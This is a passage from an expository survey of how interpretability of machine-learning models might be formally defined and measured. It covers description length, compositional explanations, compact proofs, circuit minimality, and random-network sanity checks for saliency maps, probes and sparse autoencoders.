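A short computation can produce a very long answer. For example, a perceptron might have 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and output 1 if at least 5,000 of them are 1. When all the inputs are 1, every smallest sufficient reason lists 5,000 of them. A computer finds one almost instantly, but an applicant who received it would have to read 5,000 items. Researchers in this field usually assume that shorter reasons are better, so they ask for the shortest, but even that may be too long. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research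 in which adding terms or new concepts to an explanation could increase the time people took to check it.

A more serious problem is that the definition measures difficulty relative to the size of the model. A lookup table does very well by this measure, because going through every row takes only as many steps as the table has rows. The sets of inputs that could be sufficient reasons are no more numerous than the rows, and a computer can check each against the whole table. All four tasks in Barceló and colleagues' table therefore take polynomial time, which makes lookup tables more interpretable than trees for one task and than perceptrons for another. But for 10-by-10 images, even one pass through the lookup table would take far too long. Anyone could move a network into the most interpretable class by writing it out as a lookup table, and the questions would become easy only because the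 model had become vastly larger. To prevent this, the definition needs a limit on size, or a comparison between models that compute the same function.

The grades can also overstate how hard a model is to interpret. The XOR network belongs to the class with the worst grades, but a person can answer every question about it from the four rows of its truth table. The grades describe how difficulty grows across a class in the worst case, and a single trained model doesn't have a growth rate. A trained language model and a random network belong to the same class, so they get the same grade. The worst cases in the proofs are also networks constructed to represent logical formulas, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Refaeli and colleagues note that verifiers have become much better in recent years, although verification is NP-hard in general.

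Barceló and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They present their results as a comparison between a formal measure and common opinion, and don't claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. They also want an analysis that is finer than the worst case and identifies which properties of a model make it hard to interpret in practice. The later work on the number of trees and the overlap between components partly provides this. Bassan, Amir and colleagues likewise distinguish "computational interpretability" from the more usual concern with human understanding.

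Barceló and colleagues also accept that their rankings depend on the questions, and they see finding a definition without this dependence as a challenge for future work. A single ranking seems unlikely soon. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), an overview of research on changes that do or don't alter a model's output, finds that the difficulty varies greatly with the model and the type of explanation, and is in many cases unknown. But a lender doesn't need a ranking for every question. If the law entitled rejected applicants to know the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, a lender would be guaranteed a quick answer with a single tree or perceptron, but not with a network or even two linear models that vote.

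## Interpretability as a short and faithful description

Under one definition, a model is interpretable to the extent that a faithful description of it is shorter than the model. Because this definition measures the description's size directly, it would exclude a lookup table, which can make every question about the model easy to answer, but only by being enormous.

### Three descriptions of one function

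The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models of data. Imagine that a sender has to transmit some data $\mathcal{D}$ to a receiver in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a model $M$ first, and then the corrections that turn the model's predictions into the exact data:

$$L(\mathcal{D}) = L(M) + L(\mathcal{D} \mid M)$$

Here $L$ is a length in bits. A very simple model takes few bits to send but needs many corrections, while a very elaborate one may add more bits than it saves in corrections. The best model has the smallest total length. In interpretability, the data are what the network computes, and the model $M$ is an explanation of that computation.

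Parity is a good example because it extends XOR to more inputs. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 20 inputs there are $2^{20}$ cases, and a network with 20 hidden units gets all of them right:

$$h_k = \max(0,\; x_1 + \dots + x_{20} - (k-1)) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 20$$
$$y = h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3 - 2h_4 + \dots - 2h_{20}$$

With two inputs, this is the XOR network. Each extra 1 among the inputs activates another unit, which reverses the direction of the output, so the output alternates between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has 400 weights and 20 biases, and the output layer has 20 weights and one bias, for a total of 441 parameters.

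| Description | What the sender transmits | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | One output for each of the $2^{20}$ rows, in an agreed order | 1,048,576 |
| Network | 441 parameters at 16 bits each | 7,056 |
| Sentence | "Say 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1": 38 characters at 8 bits each | 304 |

All three descriptions are completely faithful. The network is about 149 times shorter than the table, and the sentence is about 23 times shorter than the network. The receiver must already know the order of the rows to read the table, the layout of the network to reconstruct it, and English to understand the sentence.

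Suppose the sender explains the network by writing "Here are the weights". That message takes 20 characters, or 160 bits, but the receiver can't work out any outputs without the weights themselves. Sending both takes 7,216 bits, slightly more than the weights alone. The explanation is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't count toward interpretability here because it doesn't shorten the description. The same is true of the full record of a network's calculations, even though that record meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a valid explanation.

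Comparing the account's length with the model's, however, can make small models seem less interpretable and padded models more so. The XOR network has nine parameters, or 144 bits, so any sentence of more than 18 characters is longer than the network. By this comparison, one of the clearest cases of an interpretable model might not count as interpretable. If an engineer replaced each hidden unit in the parity network with ten copies, each with a tenth of the output weight, the network would be ten times longer and its score would improve, because the same sentence would still describe it. It seems better to measure the length of the shortest faithful account, counting the model's own parameters as one possible account.

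This definition ranks the test cases in a sensible order. The lengths below are based on 16 bits per number, two numbers for each question in a tree, one bit for each output in the lookup table, and 3,000 characters to a page.

| Case | Bits as it stands | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 3 inputs | 64 | Less than a line |
| XOR network | 144 | Less than a line |
| Small decision tree | 352 | A line |
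| Linear model, 10,000 inputs | 160,016 | 7 |
| Decision tree with a million leaves | 48 million | 2,000 |
| Language model, a billion parameters | 16 billion | 670,000 |
| Lookup table for 10-by-10 images | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |

These figures are upper limits, since somebody may find a shorter account, and no general method can find the shortest one. The definition could therefore require either that a short account exists or that people know one. Under the first reading, a language model might be interpretable even though nobody understands it, and nobody could show that it isn't. Under the second, which is much easier to check, the language model isn't interpretable today but could become so through research.

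### An explanation that can rebuild its components

Ward Gauderis, Thomas Dooms and colleagues give a full definition of interpretability based on description length in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They build on the diagrams of boxes and wires in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. The diagram $D$ is the model's syntax, and the functions $[\![f]\!]$ that its boxes $f$ compute are the model's semantics.

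Their first condition concerns two ways of explaining a component. One map, $I_S$, assigns explanations to boxes in the diagram, and another, $I_C$, assigns them to functions according to what those functions do. The two must agree:

$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\cdot]\!]$$

The function a box computes must determine its explanation. If two boxes compute the same function, a researcher can't label one "sarcasm" and the other "irony". The condition also requires different explanations for models with different mechanisms. An explanation based only on a model's outputs could fail this requirement, because it would describe what the model does but not how.

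This condition is still far too easy to satisfy. Someone can call every component "a mathematical function", and the two maps will agree everywhere. Gauderis and colleagues describe such an explanation as "valid but trivial", and they add a second condition, compositional faithfulness, to exclude it. There must be a way back from explanations to functions, $I_C^*$, that recovers each component to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

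$$d\big([\![f]\!],\; I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every component } f$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two functions are. In practice, a person must be able to rebuild a component from its explanation alone. The description "a mathematical function" is too vague for this. In the staircase network, "add the inputs, subtract 1 and replace a negative result with zero" is enough to rebuild $h_2$ exactly. "1 if both switches are up, otherwise 0" is enough if $d$ compares the functions only on inputs of 0 and 1, but not if the inputs can be fractions. Researchers therefore have to state where they want the match to hold. Gauderis and colleagues suggest ordinary data for a description of normal behaviour, and data from interventions for a causal claim.

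Anyone who can rebuild every component exactly can also rebuild the whole by joining the components as the diagram shows. This may not hold when the components only have to match within a tolerance, because small errors can grow as they pass through a network. If each of 20 later layers doubles an error of 0.001, the final error is more than 1,000.

### Paying for the wiring

"Here are the weights" passes both conditions, so the definition also needs a cost. Gauderis and colleagues add three lengths:

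$$L(M, I_S) = \underbrace{L(D)}_{\text{wiring}} + \underbrace{\sum_f L([\![f]\!])}_{\text{components}} + \underbrace{L(I_C)}_{\text{link to human concepts}}$$

The first two terms depend only on the model and how it is divided into components. The third is the length of the description that relates those components to human concepts. The total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation, because the explanation can be derived from the wiring, the components and their links to human concepts. Ordinary uses of minimum description length trade accuracy against brevity because the data are noisy. Researchers have the exact network, so Gauderis and colleagues instead set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it.

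Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire, and leave out the link to human concepts.

| Way of dividing up the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared first step that feeds an animal part and a colour part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
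| The same, but the colour part no longer reads the shared step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version removes one wire and the eight weights that read from it, which saves 80 bits. It also shows that the colour part works without the shared step.

An even shorter version seems possible. The first step turns 32 inputs into four numbers, and the animal part turns those into two scores. Both are linear, so a single matrix with 64 entries could replace them. Counted the same way, the total would fall to 1,136 bits. The outputs would stay the same, but the four intermediate numbers would disappear. Whether this is a better explanation depends on whether it has to be faithful to the model's internal steps or only to its outputs.

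Existing methods of studying networks differ in the same way. Some keep the architecture's own parts, such as attention heads, and so miss any mechanism that spans several of them. Others replace each component with a simpler one that closely matches it. Attribution graphs only have to match the network's overall output, so their parts needn't correspond to anything in the original. Gauderis and colleagues note that each relaxation allows simpler divisions but makes it harder to trace a claim back to the network.

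Dividing a model into understandable parts doesn't necessarily make its description short, because the description must also include the wiring between the parts. Dividing the parity network into single multiplications, additions and ReLUs, which anyone can understand, takes 860 boxes and even more wires. At 16 bits each, the wiring alone takes more than 27,000 bits, nearly four times as many as the network's parameters, and that doesn't include any of the weights. Dividing the network into layers takes only three boxes and four wires, or 112 bits, but those boxes contain all 441 parameters, so most of the description is inside the components. Gauderis and colleagues add that nobody could work out how all the parts of an exponentially large diagram interact, however simple each part was.

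They call a new division compressive if it doesn't increase the combined cost of wiring and components. Compression alone doesn't guarantee a better explanation, because the new components may be harder to relate to human concepts. Their parsimony criterion states when the whole explanation improves, or at least gets no longer:

$$\text{bits saved on wiring and components} \;\ge\; \text{extra bits for the link to human concepts}$$

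If saving 80 bits in the classifier had produced components that took 100 more bits to explain, the change wouldn't have been worth making. This criterion follows from how Gauderis and colleagues count the bits, but it is much harder to apply, because nobody has a good measure of how many extra bits an explanation needs, and the number varies from person to person. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to components people find easier to interpret, which guarantees that every compression meets the criterion. But choosing that code requires knowing beforehand what people find easy, which is much of what a definition of interpretability is supposed to tell us.

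They also hope that the diagrams will stay manageable. They cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function breaks down into parts that each depend on only a few variables, with the number of parts growing polynomially. This is more encouraging for an automated search than for a human reader. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor also consisted of simple parts but was still hard to understand.

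### Proofs as a measure of understanding

An explanation can be measured by how much calculation it saves instead of by its length in bits. Someone who understands why a network gets the right answers should be able to prove that it does without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure understanding by the length of such a proof and by how close its guaranteed accuracy is to the network's true accuracy. The length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to calculate the guaranteed accuracy.

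Two trivial proofs give a lower bound on any model's accuracy. One runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof as long as it could ever need to be. The other uses only the fact that accuracy cannot be below zero, so it takes no work and guarantees nothing. Neither requires any knowledge of how the network works internally. An explanation counts under this definition only if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than checking every input but still guarantees something useful.

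Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average. Their method is simple to explain. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and then copies whatever it attends to.

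The researchers wrote 102 different proof strategies that use more or less of this explanation. These are three of them, averaged over the networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$, about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main paths | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |

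The second proof saves work by checking simplified sequences. For the sequence 12, 7, 40, 25, it keeps the largest number and the last one in place. It fills the other places with numbers from the sequence so that at most three different numbers appear, as in 12, 12, 40, 25. Gross and colleagues prove that if these networks are right on all such simplified versions, they are also right on the original.

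The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Where the explanation doesn't specify something, the proof assumes the worst case, so the guarantee weakens when the explanation is incomplete or slightly wrong. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

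These worst-case assumptions are also the method's main weakness. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could follow for why random errors don't build up in a network. If so, a network could be much more reliable than any short proof could show.

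Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to transformers with a layer of ReLU units. The networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most of this calculation, but they described what the ReLU layer did by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues call this a null interpretation, one that gives no understanding of how the layer works. They found that the units act like the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the area is

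$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\, d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $k$ is one of a handful of frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$, so the correct answer gets the highest score. This explanation let them bound the layer's error with an amount of work proportional to its number of parameters. Their standard was lenient, since any relative error below 100% counted as a meaningful bound.

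Compact proofs can also help to settle disputes between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns a guaranteed accuracy. The program can't be fooled, because a false explanation leads to a weak guarantee and never to a false one. It works in three steps:

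1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. In this network, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the right one, so checking one of the 14,400 input pairs is enough for all of them.
2. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal network's.
3. It counts the pairs for which the ideal network's lead for the right answer is larger than that limit.

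Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair of inputs. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and they found specific ways in which many of those departed from the explanation. One of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network. Experiments that altered the networks' internal values had been less decisive. When Wu and colleagues ran the same experiments on a network that they knew the earlier explanation couldn't fit, the results still supported that explanation.

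*Evaluating Explanations* warns against reading too much into a failed proof, since people have to translate an explanation into a proof by hand and may do it badly. The earlier explanation did contain true observations. The paper still recommends the method for explanations from any source, because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

Extending this proof-based approach to large models has been difficult. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) attributes this mainly to the need to write a new proof for every model and task. It shows how one could in principle derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which describes the activity of all of a network's layers using a single list of features. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*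 (2026) aims only to prove that a finding about one input also holds for similar inputs. One of its case studies uses a model with 1,218 parameters.

Defining interpretability by proof length also requires a precise statement of what the model is supposed to do. Such a statement is easy to write for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a model that should give good answers to questions in English. One can instead prove a bound on how well a language model predicts a fixed collection of text, but a rejected loan applicant might learn nothing about their application from a short proof of that bound.

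### Why a network can't be its own circuit

Researchers who study larger models usually explain one behaviour at a time by looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components responsible for that behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found one in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left.

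To test a circuit, researchers knock out everything outside it, for example by replacing each outside component's output with its average over other sentences. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, so that knocking out the circuit itself destroys the ability. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts both on a numerical scale. If $m(C)$ is the average performance with only the components in $C$ working, $M$ is the whole model and $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, then

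$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The whole network gets the same scores, because when $C$ is $M$, there is nothing outside $C$ to knock out. Without a further condition, every network would be a perfect explanation of everything it does.

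Wang and colleagues therefore add minimality, which requires the circuit to contain no components irrelevant to the task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes testing this by removing components from the circuit to see whether the behaviour changes. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) prefers the candidate circuit with the fewest components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides the number of connections in the circuit by the number in the network, so the whole network gets the worst possible score of 1. For small circuits, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that checks logical claims, to establish whether each connection is necessary.

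Minimality serves the same purpose here as length in the other measures, and it involves a similar trade-off. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful.

The size of a circuit also depends on what researchers count. The one in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence. Neither figure includes the model's feedforward layers, which they left working throughout. Knocking out all the feedforward layers after the first stops the model from doing the task, so the circuit relies on a lot of machinery that isn't counted in its size.

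Redundancy also makes it hard to tell which parts a description can leave out. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name only when the heads that normally do so are missing. Removing one of these backup heads from the intact model might change nothing, so it would seem irrelevant in a simple test. But a description without the backup heads would wrongly predict that the model fails when the main heads are missing. Wang and colleagues include the backup heads in their circuit, but acknowledge that it still fails the hardest of their tests.

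### Short in which language, and for whom?

The parity sentence is short because English already has the word "odd". Someone could exploit this by defining a new word, "glorb", as whatever a certain language model computes. That one word would then describe the whole model faithfully.

But the receiver also needs the definition of "glorb", which is as long as the model. The third term in Gauderis and colleagues' formula is meant to account for such definitions. A general mathematical result also limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This length is the same for every object, so it hardly matters for very large ones, provided people choose the language before they see the model. For small models it can determine the outcome,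 as it does for XOR. The language must also be one the reader already knows, so a description that is short for a mathematician may be much longer for a child who first has to learn what an odd number is.

A short description can also be unreadable, like a compressed text file. Gauderis and colleagues accept that a concise description isn't always easy for people to understand, and that standard measures of length assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

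A trained network can have a short and completely faithful description that makes only its training procedure transparent. As a reader of Barnett's essay pointed out, someone with the training data and the algorithm can rebuild a network from scratch. If the receiver already has the data, the sender only needs to transmit the code, the random starting point and the order of the examples, and the receiver can then recover each component. Including the data would make the description much longer, but many training sets are public, and it seems odd for a network to become more interpretable when somebody publishes its data.

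Compact proofs handle this case better because the length of a proof includes its calculations, so a proof that began by retraining the network would usually be extremely long. Gauderis and colleagues point to recent work on measuring information for observers with limited computing power, which might allow description length to account for calculation too.

### Terabytes into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the search for short descriptions is hopeless. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to be compressed by a factor of a billion. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the computer scientist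 Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

They also argue that compression loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A small change to the parity example shows how much longer such cases can make a description. Suppose a network computes parity correctly for 99% of inputs and gives the opposite answer for the other 1%, which follow no pattern. The sentence still describes nearly everything the network does, but a faithful description must also list 10,486 exceptions. At 20 bits each, they take about 210,000 bits, almost 700 times the length of the sentence. The results on compact proofs also support the argument. The shorter proof guarantees 70.2% of sequences, which leaves about five million without a guarantee, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average.

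The argument is convincing against the idea that a single paragraph could capture everything a language model does, but few people need such a paragraph. The Linux kernel's developers manage without one, and an account of how a network works needn't list every fact the network stores. It also isn't absurd that a shorter account would point to a smaller model. The parity network is much larger than it needs to be, and training may well produce similar waste. How much of a large network is waste is an empirical question, though the limits that Lillicrap and Kording report on shrinking image networks suggest that large networks aren't almost entirely waste.

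The objection does show that "short" and "faithful" need separate limits. A hospital that wants to catch rare errors needs a description that covers rare cases, even though it may be long. Someone who only wants to know how a model usually works can accept a one-paragraph description that has many exceptions, as long as nobody presents it as complete.

### Dictionaries with too many entries

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity using a few features at a time from a learned dictionary. Engineers usually train them to reproduce the activity accurately with as few active features as possible. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey point out that this favours extremely large dictionaries in which very few features are active at a time.

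In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every input. Exactly one feature would be active each time and the reproduction would be perfect, but the dictionary would just be a lookup table. The problem shows up in its description length. Suppose there are a million inputs, and each feature is a list of 768 numbers at 8 bits each. Naming the active feature takes only about 20 bits per input, but storing the dictionary takes about 6.1 billion bits. A dictionary of 1,000 features with three active at a time needs about 30 bits per input to name them, plus some more for their strengths, but storing it takes only 6.1 million bits.

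Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey judge a sparse autoencoder by how concisely and accurately it describes the network's activity. They argue that this can prevent one useful feature from splitting undesirably into many narrow ones. They also require that people can understand each feature separately, which they call independent additivity. Without it, a reader might have to study every combination of features, so even a short list of features would be little help. They tested the approach on handwritten digits and found features that looked more interpretable, though this was a qualitative judgment on a simple task.

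*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* measures how far real features are from this independence. In the story-writing model, the strongest feature at a neuron typically accounted for only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

The same principle can apply to a network's weights instead of its activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* splits all the parameters into components that add up to the original network. Training favours simple components and the use of as few as possible for any one input. Together, these goals approximate finding the shortest description of the mechanisms the network uses on that input. A stored fact, such as that the sky is blue, could then be one component even if its weights were spread over several layers. The method largely recovered the known mechanisms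 of three small networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and mixed some mechanisms together.

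## Random networks as a test of interpretability measures

Because a random network has learned nothing, it is a useful control for any score that researchers offer as evidence of what a network has learned. The test has three premises:

1. A trained network contains learned structure, and a random network with the same architecture contains none.
2. A measure that detects learned structure gives a clearly higher score to the trained network.
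3. The measure in question gives both networks about the same score.

If all three premises are true, the measure doesn't detect learned structure. Checking the third requires an experiment, but usually an easy one, because anyone can generate random weights. The second limits the test to measures that people use as evidence of learning. A count of a model's operations gives the same result for both networks, and so do definitions based on the form of a model's equation. This isn't an objection to simulatability, because nobody takes the number of operations as a sign that a network has learned something. The same result would be a much stronger objection to a claim that someone has found the concepts inside a language model.

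### Pictures that survive scrambled weights

A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to an image network's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For the linear model $3x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is (3, −1), so changing the weights changes the map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the saliency maps in use at the time depend on a network's weights. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the ReLUs, stayed the same however much of the network was random. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program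 that outlines objects without using a trained model.

Some methods were harder to judge by eye. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, and a viewer could still make out a bird in its maps after several blocks of layers had become random. An invented example with four pixels shows why:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
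| Trained weights | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 |
| Map from trained weights | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Random weights | −1 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Map from random weights | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

Both maps are blank at the edges and strong in the middle because black pixels have the value zero. The signs are reversed, but someone looking for the shape of the object would hardly notice.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

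*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, a good method and a bad one may both highlight the digit. When the paper instead used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome also depends on how researchers draw the random weights. A method can therefore fail because the test was unable to reveal a difference.

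### Labels that only the probe could learn

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states, for example to tell nouns from verbs. The probe may learn the grammar on its own during this training, so its success does not prove that the network represents grammar, though researchers often draw that conclusion.

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels and left the network alone. In their control task, every word gets one of 45 grammatical labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. No network could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the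 results for ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real grammatical labels, but the largest does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the largest probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones.

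Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

A weakness of this method is that a probe's control score depends partly on the network. The probe can memorise a label for "dog" only if the internal state shows that the word is "dog". In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another of the paper's tests suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The survey *Understanding AI from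 the Inside* (2026) concludes only that, when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious.

### Features in language models that learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder usually has far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers often have a language model describe each feature from passages that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and the feature's interpretability score depends on how accurate those predictions are.

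In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to five versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully re-randomised | Every weight, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix preserved |
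| Re-randomised except for embeddings | The same, but each word keeps the list of numbers (its embedding) that it has in the trained model |
| Untrained | The weights that Pythia had before training |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but a word gets new random numbers each time it appears |

The researchers scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models.

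The features were less alike. In a fully re-randomised network, one feature responded to the letters "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, missing the shared letters. A feature in the trained network, by contrast, responded to phrases about economic development.

Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the high scores. Suppose a word's embedding $x$ is a mixture of a few active features $z$, so that $x = Dz$ for some matrix $D$. A random layer that multiplies by $W$ gives

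$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a mixture of the same features in new directions. The features are still there for an autoencoder to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with ReLU units can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

A further measure did separate the networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word or word fragment $t$, the spread of the feature is its entropy:

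$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. It stayed lower in the random-weight networks. Entropy isn't enough by itself, because the noise control had consistently high entropy. Some of the trained network's features had both high entropy and good descriptions, which distinguished it from the random-weight networks and the noise control.

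Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues cite, one of one-layer transformers and one of models trained on chess games, found clearer differences between trained and random networks. They reply that chess differs from language, where a concept such as "serendipitous" is easy to pick out as a sparse feature because it is rare. They claim only that the average score doesn't show autoencoders finding anything extra in trained networks, not that autoencoders find nothing extra there.

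### Randomising the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%.

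On a real language model, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose features had to stay close to random starting directions or whose parts were entirely random. These are their headline results:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the internal states | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
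| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The figures are striking, but training can still change "partly random" features a great deal. In the version that best reproduced the model's states, each feature had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A feature at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to its starting one. That is far above chance, because the model's states have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

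Versions with completely fixed random parts did worse on some measures, scoring about 0.6 for reproducing the states. With fixed feature directions, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but the score for predicting concepts in one setting was 0.70, the same as with full training. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because the dictionary is so large that some of its 73,728 features will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict against autoencoders.

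Some measures pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations on two image collections. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on one existing measure. Another measure, TAPAScore, fell to nearly zero for both the untrained autoencoder and the random activations, and the paper's own matching scores also separated these two from the trained autoencoders.

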